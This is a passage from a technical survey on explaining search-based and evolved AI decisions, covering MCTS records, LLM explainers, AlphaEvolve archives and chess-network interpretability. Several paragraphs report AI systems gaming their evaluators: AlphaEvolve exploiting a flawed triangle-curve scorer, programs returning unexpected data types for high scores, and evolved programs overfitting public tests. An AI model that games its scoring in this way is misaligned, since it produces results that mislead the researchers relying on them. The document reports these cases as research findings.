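The most useful addition for "why not" questions is a record of proven results. Each node stores the worst and best outcomes still possible, and the search narrows these bounds whenever it reaches an end of the game. If one move's best possible outcome is no better than another's worst, the program can reject the first move with certainty, however few simulations it ran.

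In a Connect Four position, the search had proved that one rejected move loses, which fully answers "why not?". The move's average of 0.2 over five simulations would have wrongly suggested that it was mildly promising. The Gomoku program also stored bounds, but they were still −1 and 1 for all three moves in the table above, so it had proved nothing about those moves.

Other additions collect more data, but on a slightly different question. The Gomoku program's second statistic, which also counts simulations where a move came up later, gave 1,090 results for K14 with an average of 0.017, far better than the −0.6 average from the five direct simulations. Those five may have been unlucky, or K14 may be a bad move now and a reasonable one later, but the user can't tell which from the record.

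Qian, Miller and Zhao (2025), in *Exploring Explainable Multi-agent MCTS-minimax Hybrids in Board Game Using Process Mining*, address the related problem that a selective tree can miss a crucial move. They add shallow minimax searches to the simulations of a checkers program to catch such moves. They propose to explain its play by applying process mining, a technique for drawing flow charts from records of business procedures, to a log of 100 games. Because such a chart summarizes many games, it may show what the program usually does next, but not why it rejected a move in one of them.

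All these additions must run during the search, so they can't help someone investigating a record that an ordinary MCTS program has already saved.

### Language models as explainers

Templates limit what people can ask. *Combining LLMs with Logic-Based Framework to Explain MCTS* (An, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lets users phrase questions freely and has a language model sort them into 26 types. The model then writes the logical expression for the question, ordinary software evaluates it on the tree, and a model turns the results into an answer. For general questions about the planner, the system looks up passages in a 3,000-word knowledge base.

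The test used 620 questions, each asked three times, and an automatic checker judged whether the answers were factually consistent with reference answers. On the first try, Llama 3.1 passed 26% of the time alone and 68% with the logic layer. GPT-4o went from 42% to 72%. The logic layer helps, but more than a quarter of first answers still failed with it. The checker also makes mistakes, so the exact rates are less informative than the size of the improvement.

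Lu and colleagues leave out the logic because experts have to rewrite the templates and formulas whenever the planning problem changes. Their system works from the saved tree in four steps:

- Intent extraction. A language model, Llama 3.3, turns the question into a structured form: the type of question, the situation, the action and, if there is one, the sequence of actions.
- Answerability check. The system decides whether the tree contains enough evidence about that action.
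- Targeted expansion. If it doesn't, the planner runs new simulations from the node in question rather than starting the whole search again.
- Answer generation. The language model writes an answer from the visit counts, value estimates and risk figures.

Lu and colleagues tested the system on FrozenLake, a small game in which an agent must cross an icy grid to a goal without falling into a hole. The ice is slippery, so the agent often moves in a direction it didn't choose. The team wrote 21 questions, paired each with a saved tree, and marked the right result for each step by hand.

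| Step | What they checked | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Intent extraction | Type of question | 18 of 21 |
| Intent extraction | Situation | 20 of 21 |
| Intent extraction | Action | 15 of 21 |
| Intent extraction | Sequence of actions | 19 of 21 |
| Answerability check | Whether the tree had enough evidence | 21 of 21 |
| Targeted expansion | Not evaluated separately | – |
| Answer generation | Mentions the agent's chosen action | 16 of 21 |
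| Answer generation | Mentions risk | 19 of 21 |
| Answer generation | Mentions the action the user asked about | 19 of 19 |
| Answer generation | Passes all three checks | 15 of 21 |

Two of these counts differ between the paper's text and its results table. The text gives 15 of 21 for the agent's action and 16 of 18 for the user's. The counts above come from the table, where they match the percentages beside them.

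The model got the action wrong in six of the 21 questions. This is a serious weakness for "why not" questions, where the action is often the foil. An explainer that mistakes Up for Down may accurately answer the wrong question. The mistake also affects targeted expansion, because the planner will run its new simulations on the wrong branch. Lu and colleagues saw no need to evaluate targeted expansion separately because the earlier steps determine where it starts.

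The perfect score for the answerability check is little evidence that the check can be automated, because it used fixed rules and had a human in the loop. The judgement is also hard to automate because no single number of simulations is enough in every case. Five were enough for the Connect Four move that the search had proved lost, but 95 were not enough to separate E12 from K12 in Gomoku.

The checks on the answers are the weakest part of the evaluation. They test whether an answer mentions the right things, but not whether its claims about them are true. Lu and colleagues describe the checks as initial and plan user studies.

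### An answer that contradicts itself

Lu and colleagues print one answer in full. The user asks why the agent chose Left, and the answer gives the following figures for the actions it discusses.

| Action | Average value | Risk in the argument | Risk in the list of data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left (chosen) | −0.733 | Not given | 58.4% |
| Down | −0.789 | 34.1% | 78.4% |
| Right | −0.761 | 60.0% | 60.0% |

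The answer gives Down's high risk as one reason the agent rejected it, and puts that risk at 34.1%. A few lines later, it puts the same risk at 78.4%. If 34.1% is correct, Down was by far the safest of the three options and the argument fails. The argument holds if the risk was 78.4%, but then the figure offered as evidence for it is false.

The language model had the tree statistics and still produced the contradiction. The keyword checks wouldn't catch it either, since the answer names the chosen action and mentions risk. Lu and colleagues criticize the answer for its length and for ignoring one of the available actions, but don't comment on the two figures. A simple script could have found the mismatch by comparing every number in the answer with the record. Explainers that insert the numbers into fixed text, such as the 2024 system by An and colleagues, largely avoid this kind of error.

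The rules of the game suggest that the 34.1% risk is wrong and that 78.4% is plausible. Lu and colleagues appear to have used the standard four-by-four map, on which the agent's square has a hole on either side. On slippery ice, the agent goes in the intended direction a third of the time and slips to each side a third of the time. If it tries to go down, it therefore has a two-in-three chance of falling into a hole on that move alone.

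The same map shows a less obvious error. Whether the agent tries to go left or right, it falls into a hole, moves up or moves down, each a third of the time. The two moves are therefore equally good, and the gap between −0.733 and −0.761 is only random variation in the simulations. Yet the answer gives Left's lower estimated risk and higher estimated value as reasons to prefer it. The higher average may well be why the program chose Left, but it isn't evidence that Left is better. A user would learn more if the answer said that Left and Right are equivalent and that Down is dangerous because of the holes.

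### What a new search can and cannot add

When a saved tree contains little evidence about an alternative, the natural remedy is to expand the search there. Baier and Kaisers argue that explaining a search should include building "the searches that could have happened", such as one that explores the queen capture more thoroughly. Like replanning with a constraint, this can show the user what is wrong with the alternative, or that the user was right.

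Simulations run after the decision show what the program would have found with more time, not what it had found when it chose. If software mixes the new results with the original ones, the record is no longer an audit trail. Suppose the program rejected K14 after five simulations. When someone later asks about K14, the program runs 1,000 more, and K14 wins 40% of them. An explainer reading the enlarged tree could report that the program rejected K14 because it won only 40% of about 1,000 simulations. The decision was right, but the explanation overstates how thoroughly the program examined K14 before rejecting it.

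If K14 instead wins 60% of the new simulations, that alone doesn't show that the program was careless. Baier and Kaisers warn about hindsight because a search can divide its limited time sensibly and still miss the best move.

The software in *Towards Explainable MCTS* has a "think about" command, which makes the program search a suggested move further before anyone acts on its recommendation. Those simulations belong in the record of the decision because they can change it. Simulations run after the decision don't belong in that record, and they may not even show what the original program would have found, because MCTS involves chance, and two runs on the same problem can build different trees and recommend different actions.

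Existing systems handle the distinction unevenly. An and colleagues put the new search in a separate tree. Their sample answer to the dispatcher is that the planner looked at 74 futures it hadn't considered before, and that the passenger would arrive about 33 minutes early in 84% of them. This is mostly clear, but the answer presents the new search as a deeper look into the planner's "decision-making process", which was already over. Lu and colleagues describe growing the existing tree from the chosen node. Unless the software first saves a copy, the new simulations will change the visit counts and value estimates that the decision was based on.

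An explainer should therefore keep the original tree unchanged, store any later search separately, and say whether each number comes from the original tree or a later search. In the K14 example below, the new search's results are invented. The answer could have three parts.

| Part of the answer | Source | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| What the program had found when it chose | The original tree | "Before playing K12, the program simulated K14 five times and won once." |
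| What it found afterwards | A separate tree, saved with its date, program version, settings and number of simulations | "After your question, a new search simulated K14 1,000 times and won 600." |
| What follows | Both trees | "With more time, the program might have played K14. It did not have this evidence when it chose K12." |

The explainer shouldn't average the old and new results, because the average would describe neither search. If the original tree has no simulations of a move, the explainer should report that the program never examined it, not that the program found it worse. A chess student may care only about the new results. An accident inspector who wants to know whether the system had considered a safer option needs the old results, which no later search can supply.

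## Whether program archives explain the programs they produce

People can read and run the code in a program archive, so the archive could explain both how the winning program works and how the search found it. It often explains one much better than the other.

### Programs that mathematicians have learned from

Google DeepMind's FunSearch was among the first systems to get new results on open problems by evolving code. According to *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026), its programs built record-sized cap sets (sets of points in a grid with no three on a line) and found better rules for bin packing. FunSearch evolved a single function of at most 10 to 20 lines, so people could easily read the whole result. Its successor, AlphaEvolve, evolves whole files that can be hundreds of lines long.

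Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. It matched the best known solutions to most of them and improved on several. On some problems they used a "generalizer mode", in which a program has to work for every size of the problem. This mode produced the most readable code.

One test was the old puzzle of how far a stack of n identical blocks can extend past the edge of a table. The answer, in block widths, is half the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n, which is slightly more than one block width for four blocks. Georgiev and colleagues gave AlphaEvolve the scoring code without describing the puzzle. Within two rounds, it wrote a correct program that calculated each block's position from the average position of the blocks above it. In the next round, it rewrote the program to use the sums 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 +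 … directly. The rewritten program builds the same stack but makes the pattern much easier to see.

A harder problem concerned Kakeya sets. Take a p × p × p grid, where p is a prime number and lines wrap around at the edges. A Kakeya set contains a line in every direction, and mathematicians want to know how small such a set can be. For primes that are one more than a multiple of four, AlphaEvolve found a general recipe for a set of at most

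¼p³ + ⅞p² − ⅛

points, slightly better than the earlier bound. For p = 5, that is 53 of the 125 points. The recipe is short enough to write as a formula.

Georgiev and colleagues compared AlphaEvolve's four-dimensional construction with the literature. Apart from trivial changes of variable, it differed from a published construction only inside a single three-dimensional slice of the space. They had not explicitly given AlphaEvolve the paper containing the published construction. A score alone would not have shown them how much of the result was new.

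Reading the code can also show that a score is misleading. In another problem, AlphaEvolve had to find N numbers that produce few different sums and few different products modulo a prime. In the best known construction, the larger of these two counts is about N^(3/2), and AlphaEvolve did slightly better for primes near a billion. Deep Think, a Google reasoning model, worked out from the code how the program built its sets. Georgiev and colleagues then recognised that the method was related to a classic construction, and concluded that its advantage came from the small size of the sets and would become negligible as they grew.

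### Programs that work for no visible reason

Georgiev and colleagues used a "search mode" when they only wanted a good object and did not care about understanding the code. In this mode, each program gets a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve the best object found so far. The final result often comes from a chain of specialised programs, which they say are hard to interpret. For a problem about spreading points over a sphere, the programs typically checked a few small cases one by one and then ran an optimisation procedure that could be long or obscure.

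People can still study the objects that such programs find, which sometimes helps. In one problem about pairs of random variables, the best distributions resembled bell curves, which led the mathematicians to a general theorem. In another problem, the best object was a highly irregular function with 50,000 steps.

Even a program written in generalizer mode may not show why it succeeds. Problem 6 of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad asks for the fewest rectangular tiles that cover a 2025 × 2025 grid while leaving exactly one square uncovered in each row and column. When n is a perfect square, the answer for an n × n grid is n + 2√n − 3, which gives 2,112 tiles for n = 2025. AlphaEvolve found optimal tilings for perfect squares. Some of its programs generated them directly, but others, according to Georgiev and colleagues, reached a solution by chance without identifying the principle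 behind it. One program, scored only on perfect squares, produced optimal tilings for those sizes but inconsistent results for others.

That program's source code is what Kulesza and colleagues would call a sound and complete account of how it places the tiles. A reader could not learn from it why no tiling uses fewer tiles, because nothing in the code depends on that fact.

A similar limit applies when the program models something else. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior Between Humans and LLMs* (2026) used AlphaEvolve to write programs that predict how people and language models play repeated rock-paper-scissors. The paper treats the programs as hypotheses about the players, and analyses the simplest ones that fit the data well rather than the best-fitting ones. The code fully explains how each prediction was made, but the players may have chosen their moves in some other way.

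*ResearchEVO* (2026), which describes a competing system, makes a stronger criticism. It says that AlphaEvolve's most celebrated result, an improvement on Strassen's method for multiplying matrices, is a set of coefficients whose optimality no human can explain. The competing system tracks changes to a program's logic separately from changes to its structure, to let readers attribute each improvement to one or the other. This makes the history easier to follow, but labelling a change does not prove that it caused the improvement. The criticism omits that anyone can check whether AlphaEvolve's coefficients multiply matrices correctly by expanding the algebra, without knowing where they came from.

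### What 121 archives contain

Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, describe how 11 mathematicians used AlphaEvolve in more than 2,300 experiments over three months. One experiment can generate tens of thousands of programs, often thousands of lines long, and Bäuerle and colleagues think showing people all of them has limited value. Their dashboard instead shows the best scores, a tree of the candidates and a summary of any program the user selects.

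The best evidence on what such archives contain comes from EvoTrace, a dataset that Pelleriti and colleagues built from 121 smaller runs. The runs used four open-source frameworks and five language models on 16 tasks, six of them mathematical problems and ten from programming contests. The archives hold 10,672 different programs.

The winning programs have short lineages. In runs that typically produced about 100 programs, the median winner was six steps from the starting program on the mathematical tasks and four on the contest tasks. Someone tracing a winning program's origin may therefore need to read only about six versions. Pelleriti and colleagues conclude that the runs used most of their search budget on branches that contributed nothing to the winner.

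That conclusion may be too strong, because a lineage includes only a program's official parents, and the language model may also have seen other programs in its prompt. One of the four frameworks, GEPA, writes lessons from earlier attempts into its prompts, so a failed program could influence the winner without being its ancestor. EvoTrace stores the prompts, so researchers could look for such influence there, but following the chain of parents would not reveal it.

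In the median run, about 30% of the lines that the language model added had been deleted earlier in the same lineage, and this share grew over time in 118 of the 121 runs. In one run on a geometry problem, the model changed a setting from 0.99992 to 0.99988, restored the old value within five rounds, deleted it again four rounds later and restored it again five rounds after that. A reader who looks only at the latest edit could therefore mistake an abandoned idea for a new one.

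Pelleriti and colleagues describe the repeated lines behind the 30% figure as identical to the deleted ones, character for character. According to their appendix, however, the figure also includes lines that differ only in their numbers, as well as changes to comments and spacing. The share of exact repeats may therefore be lower than 30%.

Pelleriti and colleagues also had a language model sort the edits into nine types. The most common was tuning, which changes numerical settings and leaves the algorithm alone. The edits most likely to raise the score were of other types:

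- Adding or removing an outside software library went with 3.58 times the odds of an improvement.
- Making the code more efficient went with 1.61 times the odds.
- Replacing a core part of the algorithm went with 1.55 times the odds.

The first figure is the least reliable. It rests on only 104 edits, and outside libraries were the only edit type where the language model's labels did not agree well with a human's. About two thirds of all edits had more than one label, so an edit that added a library may have succeeded because of something else it changed.

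### Which change mattered

An edit from EvoTrace shows the difficulty. The task was to place points so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible. At round 38 of one run, the language model made one edit that deleted the program's final optimisation phase, cut the number of restarts from 35 to 25, lengthened each attempt from 250,000 steps to 280,000, and adjusted two other settings. The score rose by 0.067.

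The lineage shows that this edit came just before the improvement, but not whether the deletion or the new settings produced it. Finding out would require an ablation, which here means running one version with only the deletion and another with only the new settings. The table gives the gains over the parent program expected under three simple explanations.

| Version | Only the deletion mattered | Only the settings mattered | Both were necessary |
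|---|---|---|---|
| Phase kept, old settings (the parent) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Phase deleted, old settings | 0.067 | 0 | 0 |
| Phase kept, new settings | 0 | 0.067 | 0 |
| Phase deleted, new settings (the child) | 0.067 | 0.067 | 0.067 |

The archive contains only the first and last rows, which are the same under all three explanations. The program also makes random choices, so each version would need several runs. EvoReplay, the software package that accompanies EvoTrace, supports this kind of test, but the published experiments focus on replay and tuning.

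### Replaying 36 breakthroughs

For the replay experiment, Pelleriti and colleagues chose 36 points where a run had found a new best program. They gave a language model the saved prompt from each point ten more times. Most of the new programs ran and passed the evaluator's checks, but they almost never matched the original program. Their median score was 76% of the original's.

Results varied. In one circle-packing example, the new programs scored almost exactly as well as the original. In another, only half passed the evaluator.

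Pelleriti and colleagues conclude that the improvement in score is broadly reproducible even though the program is not. The 0.76 figure does not establish this, because it compares total scores, and most of a total may come from the parent. Suppose that the parent scored 2.50 and the breakthrough 2.60. A replay with 0.76 of the breakthrough's score would get 1.98, which is worse than the parent. A more informative measure would be

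(replay score − parent score) / (original score − parent score)

With the same invented numbers, a replay that scored 2.58 would have recovered 80% of the improvement, and one that scored 2.50 would have recovered none. In one of the published examples, the new programs reached 0.96 of the original score. Pelleriti and colleagues describe the pattern as a return to the parent. The ratio can therefore be high even when the whole improvement is lost.

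The experiment shows that the winning program was one of many the same prompt could have produced, so an explanation of why the search ended with this program rather than another has to include chance.

### How much tuning alone could achieve

The tuning experiment separates a program's structure from its numerical settings. Pelleriti and colleagues write a program as s(θ), where s is the structure and θ the list of settings. They hold the structure of one program, s₀, fixed and look for the settings that give the highest score, f:

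f\*_BO(s₀) = max over θ of f(s₀(θ))

"BO" stands for Bayesian optimisation, a method that uses the results so far to decide which settings to try next. The tuning gap is the final score of the evolutionary run minus this maximum:

Δ(s₀) = f\*_evo − f\*_BO(s₀)

A large positive gap suggests that the later rounds produced a better structure. A gap of zero or less means that adjusting the numbers in the earlier program would have done at least as well.

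Pelleriti and colleagues can only estimate the maximum. A language model chose up to eight settings in each program, and the optimiser tried 24 combinations. Tuning improved 22 of 36 programs taken from the middle of runs, left eight unchanged and made six worse. The tuned program matched or beat the final score of the whole run in 13 of the 15 cases where they compared the two. In the most extreme case, the evolutionary search finished at 0.521, while tuning an earlier program from the same run reached 0.886.

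Twenty-four trials of different numbers would have done as well as the last few edits in the lineage, so a reader of the archive may be wrong to credit those edits with new ideas. The edits did still produce the improvement in the actual run. The tuned programs also owe their structure to the earlier rounds, so the result is not evidence that the evolutionary search as a whole was unnecessary.

### Why the language model proposed a change

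Ablation can show that deleting a phase raised the score, and replay can show that the same prompt often leads to such a deletion, but neither shows what happened inside the language model when it proposed the change.

Pelleriti and colleagues varied the prompt on one contest problem, asking the same model for either a list of changes or a complete new program. When the model wrote changes, 20% of the altered lines were old lines with different numbers, compared with 2% when it wrote complete programs. Some of the retuning of constants in an archive may therefore come from the format of the request rather than from the problem.

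Georgiev and colleagues saw an even larger effect from a hint. They asked AlphaEvolve for small Nikodym sets, which are close relatives of Kakeya sets, in a q × q grid. Without a hint, its sets left out on the order of q·log q points. The researchers then told it that a set could leave out about q^(3/2) points, but not how to build one. When q is large, such a set leaves out far more points, though both kinds still contain nearly all of the q² points. With the hint, AlphaEvolve immediately began to find sets that left out a number of points proportional to q^(3/2). If the archive did not include the prompts, a reader would see the code suddenly improve and not know that a person's hint had caused it.

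Some archives also include the model's stated reasons. A valid derivation is good evidence that an answer is correct, but much weaker evidence of how the model found it. In the block-stacking problem, the model argued that the best stack makes each balance condition as tight as possible, then derived the positions. Anyone can check this argument, but the puzzle is well known, so the model might have remembered the answer and written the derivation to fit it. When Georgiev and colleagues tested AlphaEvolve on several classical inequalities, it guessed the right kind of function within a round or two, which they took as a sign that the model had recognised the problem.

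### Whether the program is right

The archive also records why the search kept each program, and the reason is usually a high score. That score can be wrong, as it was for programs described by Bäuerle and colleagues that got high scores from the evaluator by returning an unexpected type of data.

In one of Georgiev and colleagues' experiments, the scoring method contained a mistake. AlphaEvolve had to trace a curve that shows the fewest triangles a network can contain for a given number of links. It supplied 100 points, which the evaluator joined with straight lines, and a smaller area under the lines earned a better score. Parts of the true curve bulge upwards, and AlphaEvolve placed its points so that the straight lines cut off these bulges, which gave it a better score than the proven optimum. The researchers noticed because they already knew the right answer, but on an open problem they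 could have mistaken the same score for a discovery.

The contest tasks allow a more systematic check because the organisers also have private tests, while the evolutionary systems received only public test scores. For 30 runs, Pelleriti and colleagues compared the starting program with the one that scored highest on the public tests.

| Framework | Runs compared | Better on private tests too | No change on private tests | Worse on private tests |
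|---|---|---|---|---|
| EvoX | 8 | 0 | 5 | 3 |
| GEPA | 7 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| OpenEvolve | 9 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| ShinkaEvolve | 6 | 4 | 0 | 2 |

Pelleriti and colleagues write that two of the frameworks did worse on the private tests in at least 30% of cases, but by these counts there were three. Some losses were only one or three rating points, but others were severe. On one problem, ShinkaEvolve lost 1,610 points on the private tests even though its public score had risen, while OpenEvolve gained 1,606. It would be true of both runs that the system kept the program because it scored highest, but a contestant couldn't use that explanation to decide which program to submit.

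A mathematical proof can show that a program's method works in cases its score doesn't cover. AlphaEvolve had tested its recipe for three-dimensional Kakeya sets on many large primes, but no finite set of tests could cover every prime. Deep Think then derived an exact formula for the size of the set and a proof that the recipe works. AlphaProof, another Google DeepMind system, translated the proof into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

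The checked proof covers every prime of the right kind, including those that AlphaEvolve never tried, and it would remain valid if someone deleted the archive. A mathematician who doubted the formula could not settle the matter by reading the archive. The proof doesn't record the prompts, the failed programs or the order in which the ideas arrived, so a historian would learn very little from it about the discovery.

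Proofs also differ in how much they explain. The three-dimensional ones are mostly long but elementary counting. In four dimensions, Deep Think's proof revealed a connection to elliptic curves, which explains why the formula for the set's size includes an irregular term of order p^(3/2). This explanation is more interesting, but the proof was too difficult for AlphaProof, so the mathematicians checked it by hand.

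For Nikodym sets in three dimensions, the archive shows where the mathematicians started but doesn't contain the set in their proof. AlphaEvolve produced a construction from complicated surfaces that was hard to analyse with Deep Think. The mathematicians replaced these surfaces with simpler ones, added an argument from probability, and proved a better result than any known before.

### Systems that use their own lineage

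In 2026, developers began to build systems that summarise lineages and use the summaries themselves. *HGM-Dual* (Paul, Quan and colleagues, 2026) extends the Huxley–Gödel Machine (HGM), which, like the earlier Darwin Gödel Machine, keeps a tree of versions of an AI agent. An editor program rewrites the prompts, tools and procedures around the underlying language model, which stays the same. People can use the tree to trace unsafe code to its origin, but HGM's editor receives mainly the version it is about to change and that version's test results.

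Paul and colleagues found that this wastes effort. In a search for a better shopping agent, 41.8% of HGM's edits repeated a pattern already in the tree, and 19.4% aimed at a kind of error that the parent had never made. Their new system, HGM-Dual, saves a record of each edit with five parts:

- a summary of the edit
- the functions that it added or removed, and those that the agent used
- the change in score from parent to child
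- the change in how often each type of error occurred
- the effects on the agent's behaviour

The editor then receives a summary of these records for all the ancestors of the program it is about to change. When each method was allowed 4,000 test plans, HGM-Dual's best agent got 64.4% of travel-planning cases entirely right, compared with 56.3% for the strongest alternative. On shopping, the figures were 66.7% and 60.8%. The system also directs some edits at the parent program's most common errors, so this comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the ancestor summaries.

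Paul and colleagues call the records "edit–outcome attribution". Each score change is the child's score minus the parent's, so an edit that changes several things has the same problem as the triangle example above. The summaries also cover only direct ancestors and omit failures in other branches. The editor may therefore repeat an idea that has already failed elsewhere, although such repetition was part of the reason for building the system.

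An archive that serves the search well may also leave out what a later reader needs. HGM-Dual generates up to three children at a time, adds the best one to its archive and discards the others. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes a similar rule in AlphaEvolve, which returns only top-ranked, correct programs to its database. The absence of a program from the archive therefore doesn't show that the system never tried it.

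*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that improves its evaluators along with the agents they judge. When a better evaluator replaces an old one, the system keeps the programs but erases every score that depended on the old evaluator. This makes sense for the search, because scores from different evaluators aren't comparable. Suppose, however, that the old evaluator gave program 12 a high score, and the system therefore chose it as the parent of program 30. After the replacement, the archive still shows that 30 came from 12, but it no longer contains the score that led to the choice, and a new evaluation might rank program 12 near the bottom. Unless the developers keep a separate log of the old scores, a reader couldn't tell why the search built on program 12.

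## How much can be read from a policy network without a search record

A policy network saves no list of alternatives, but an engineer with the network and the exact input can rerun the forward pass and record every intermediate value. AlphaZero's chess network produces about 330,000 of these values, called activations, for one position, and none of them has a label. Interpretability researchers look for their meaning mainly by probing and causal intervention. In probing, they train a simple program to read something from the activations, such as whether the king is in danger. In causal intervention, they change some activations and check whether the output changes.

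### Chess concepts in AlphaZero

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, asked whether a network that had never seen a human game had nevertheless learned ideas that human players use. They took positions from 100,000 human games and calculated the value of many chess concepts in each. Some concepts were Stockfish 8's hand-written terms, such as king safety and mobility. Another 116 were their own, such as forks and pins. For each numerical concept, at each layer of the network, they fitted a probe of the form

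predicted value = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + b

The z's are the layer's activations, and fitting chooses the weights w and the constant b. A penalty on large weights kept the probes simple, so that they could not do the chess calculations themselves. McGrath and colleagues then scored each probe on new positions by r², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average. For Stockfish 8's total score, r² exceeded 0.75 after ten layers of the trained network.

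A probe's high accuracy alone proves little, because the board already contains everything needed to calculate these concepts, and the network can only make that information easier to read. McGrath and colleagues therefore also fitted probes to the raw board, and found that many concepts were easier to read from inside the network. Probes for whether the opponent threatens checkmate became more accurate from layer to layer. They concluded that the network itself looks at least one move ahead, so not all lookahead happens in the search.

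The probes' errors were also informative. In the 12 positions where one probe most overrated White compared with Stockfish's formula, White could take Black's queen. AlphaZero's network has to account for such exchanges, while Stockfish's formula doesn't need to because Stockfish's search follows them to the end.

McGrath and colleagues also predicted the network's value estimate from the concepts. Early in training, material predicted it best, and king safety and mobility became important only later. This breakdown resembles the itemised leaf score that Stockfish used before it switched to a neural network. But a probe shows only that information is present, not that the network uses it, and the network may be tracking something else that correlates with king safety.

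Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) warn more broadly, in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, that probing and even causal analysis can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. The title refers to a brain-scanning study in which researchers using standard statistics found signs of social emotion in a dead salmon.

### Look-ahead inside one forward pass

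Leela's policy network keeps a separate set of activations for each of the 64 squares, so researchers can check which squares' activations hold a piece of information. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) uses this to test whether the network plans ahead. In one of the paper's positions, White's only winning move is knight to g6. Black has to capture the knight with a pawn, and White's rook then gives checkmate on h4. The activations for h4 should hardly matter if the network picked the knight move from its look alone, but they may hold information about the rook if the network looks ahead.

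The test, called activation patching, has four steps:

1. Run the network on the position and note the probability of the right move.
2. Make a small change to the position, such as removing a piece, that affects which move is best, and run the network again.
3. Run the original position once more, but replace the activations of one square at one layer with those from the changed position.
4. Measure how far the probability of the right move falls.

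Jenner and colleagues used about 22,500 puzzles that Leela's network solves and a weaker network doesn't. Patching the landing square of the follow-up move (h4, where the rook lands in the example) at layer 10 had an average effect large enough to lower a probability from 50% to 13%. Patching the most influential of the 61 squares with no special role would lower it only to about 37%.

They also found a component that carries information from the follow-up move's square back to the first move's square. In over 10% of the puzzles, setting a single number in that component to zero had an effect large enough to cut a 50% probability to 18% or less. A probe could also read the follow-up move's landing square with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% on an untrained copy of the network, which answers much of the dead-salmon worry.

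The puzzles were unusually likely to need look-ahead, so the results are weak evidence about ordinary positions. Jenner and colleagues also traced only one line of play and did not test whether the network compares several.

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, tested a chess network on 609 puzzles. Disturbing the squares that mattered to one line of play often made the network choose the alternative line. A forward pass can therefore take more than one continuation into account, although its output lists none of them. Cruz also found traces of look-ahead as far as the player's fourth move, where a probe's accuracy was low but better than on a random network.

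The mechanism varies with the type of position, however. The component that Jenner and colleagues identified matters most when the opponent captures the piece that has just moved. Cruz found no single component of this kind with a strong effect in positions where the three moves all land on different squares. A researcher who has explained one decision may therefore need a new analysis to explain the next.

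### Plans in a Sokoban agent

Sokoban is a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes around a warehouse onto marked squares. Boxes can't be pulled, so a careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable, and players have to plan. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that learned the game by trial and error, with no built-in search procedure or model of the game.

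Bush and colleagues probed the agent for concepts that a planner would need, watched plans form in its activations, and then altered those activations, which confirmed that the plans affected its behaviour. The process closely resembled a search that works forwards and backwards at once, on several parts of the puzzle in parallel. The agent began to form plans at the same stage of training as it began to play better when given extra computing time. Sandmann and colleagues cite work on Sokoban by Taufeeque and colleagues as further evidence that networks can learn to plan.

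This weakens the earlier claim that an agent without search has no alternatives or expected outcomes of its own to report. If researchers alter a plan and the agent's behaviour changes, the plan is part of the decision, as the leaf score of 0.2 was in the two-move example. Researchers can read a search tree directly, but they can read the plan only after building and testing probes.

### When the network finds the right move and plays another

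Finding look-ahead in a network doesn't show that the look-ahead determined the move. Sandmann and colleagues used a technique called the logit lens, feeding the output of each intermediate layer of Leela's network directly into the final move-choosing stage to see which move the network would have played if it had stopped there. On the 8,648 puzzles described earlier, the right move ranks first at some intermediate layer and then drops from first place.

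The look-ahead still worked in the puzzles that the network failed to solve. A probe read the follow-up move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on puzzles that the network solves. In 63.4% of the failed puzzles, the network favored the right move until the last step of the final layer.

Sandmann and colleagues suspected a learned preference for safe play, because 87.3% of the puzzles involve a sacrifice and the network usually chose a quiet move instead. They measured the preference at each layer as

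Δc = Σ π(m) × [c(after m) − c(before m)]

where π(m) is the probability that the layer gives to move m, c is one of Stockfish 8's terms, and the sum covers all legal moves. Suppose that a quiet move improves king safety by 10 hundredths of a pawn and a sacrifice reduces it by 30. A layer that gives the quiet move 40% and the sacrifice 60% has a Δc of 4 − 18 = −14. One that gives them 80% and 20% has a Δc of 8 − 6 = +2. Leela's late layers shifted towards safety in this way.

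The researchers then pushed the activations near the end of the network in the direction that puts less weight on avoiding the opponent's threats. This recovered 71.7% of the 8,648 puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, it raised the share solved from 88.6% to 92.4%, far more than pushing in random directions did.

Some of that gain probably comes from more aggressive play in general, which suits puzzles. With the intervention, the network also solved about a third of the puzzles in the general set that no layer had solved before, but it failed 129 that it had previously got right. Still, the intervention gives a tested reason why the network assigns a low prior to many winning sacrifices, and no search tree contains that reason.

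### Concepts that AlphaZero could teach grandmasters

McGrath and colleagues could look only for concepts that chess players already had. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues used search trees to look for new ones.

The researchers used AlphaZero's training history to select complex positions and extracted concepts from the network's activations on them. They kept a concept only if they could teach it to another AI agent and if it was novel when they compared human games with AlphaZero's. Because such a concept may have no name, they illustrated each one with puzzles. Four of the world's top grandmasters studied the puzzles, which let the researchers check that people could understand and apply the concepts. For an explanation, the researchers gave the grandmasters the part of AlphaZero's search tree that the concept had motivated.

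The network's activations supplied a concept that applies to many positions, and the search tree showed what that concept leads to in one of them. Both were needed, because a grandmaster could not have interpreted an unlabelled direction in the activations, and a tree alone would not have shown what the positions had in common. The method has only been shown to work for top experts, and it explains each plan by a single concept, although a real plan may combine several.

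### How readable single neurons are

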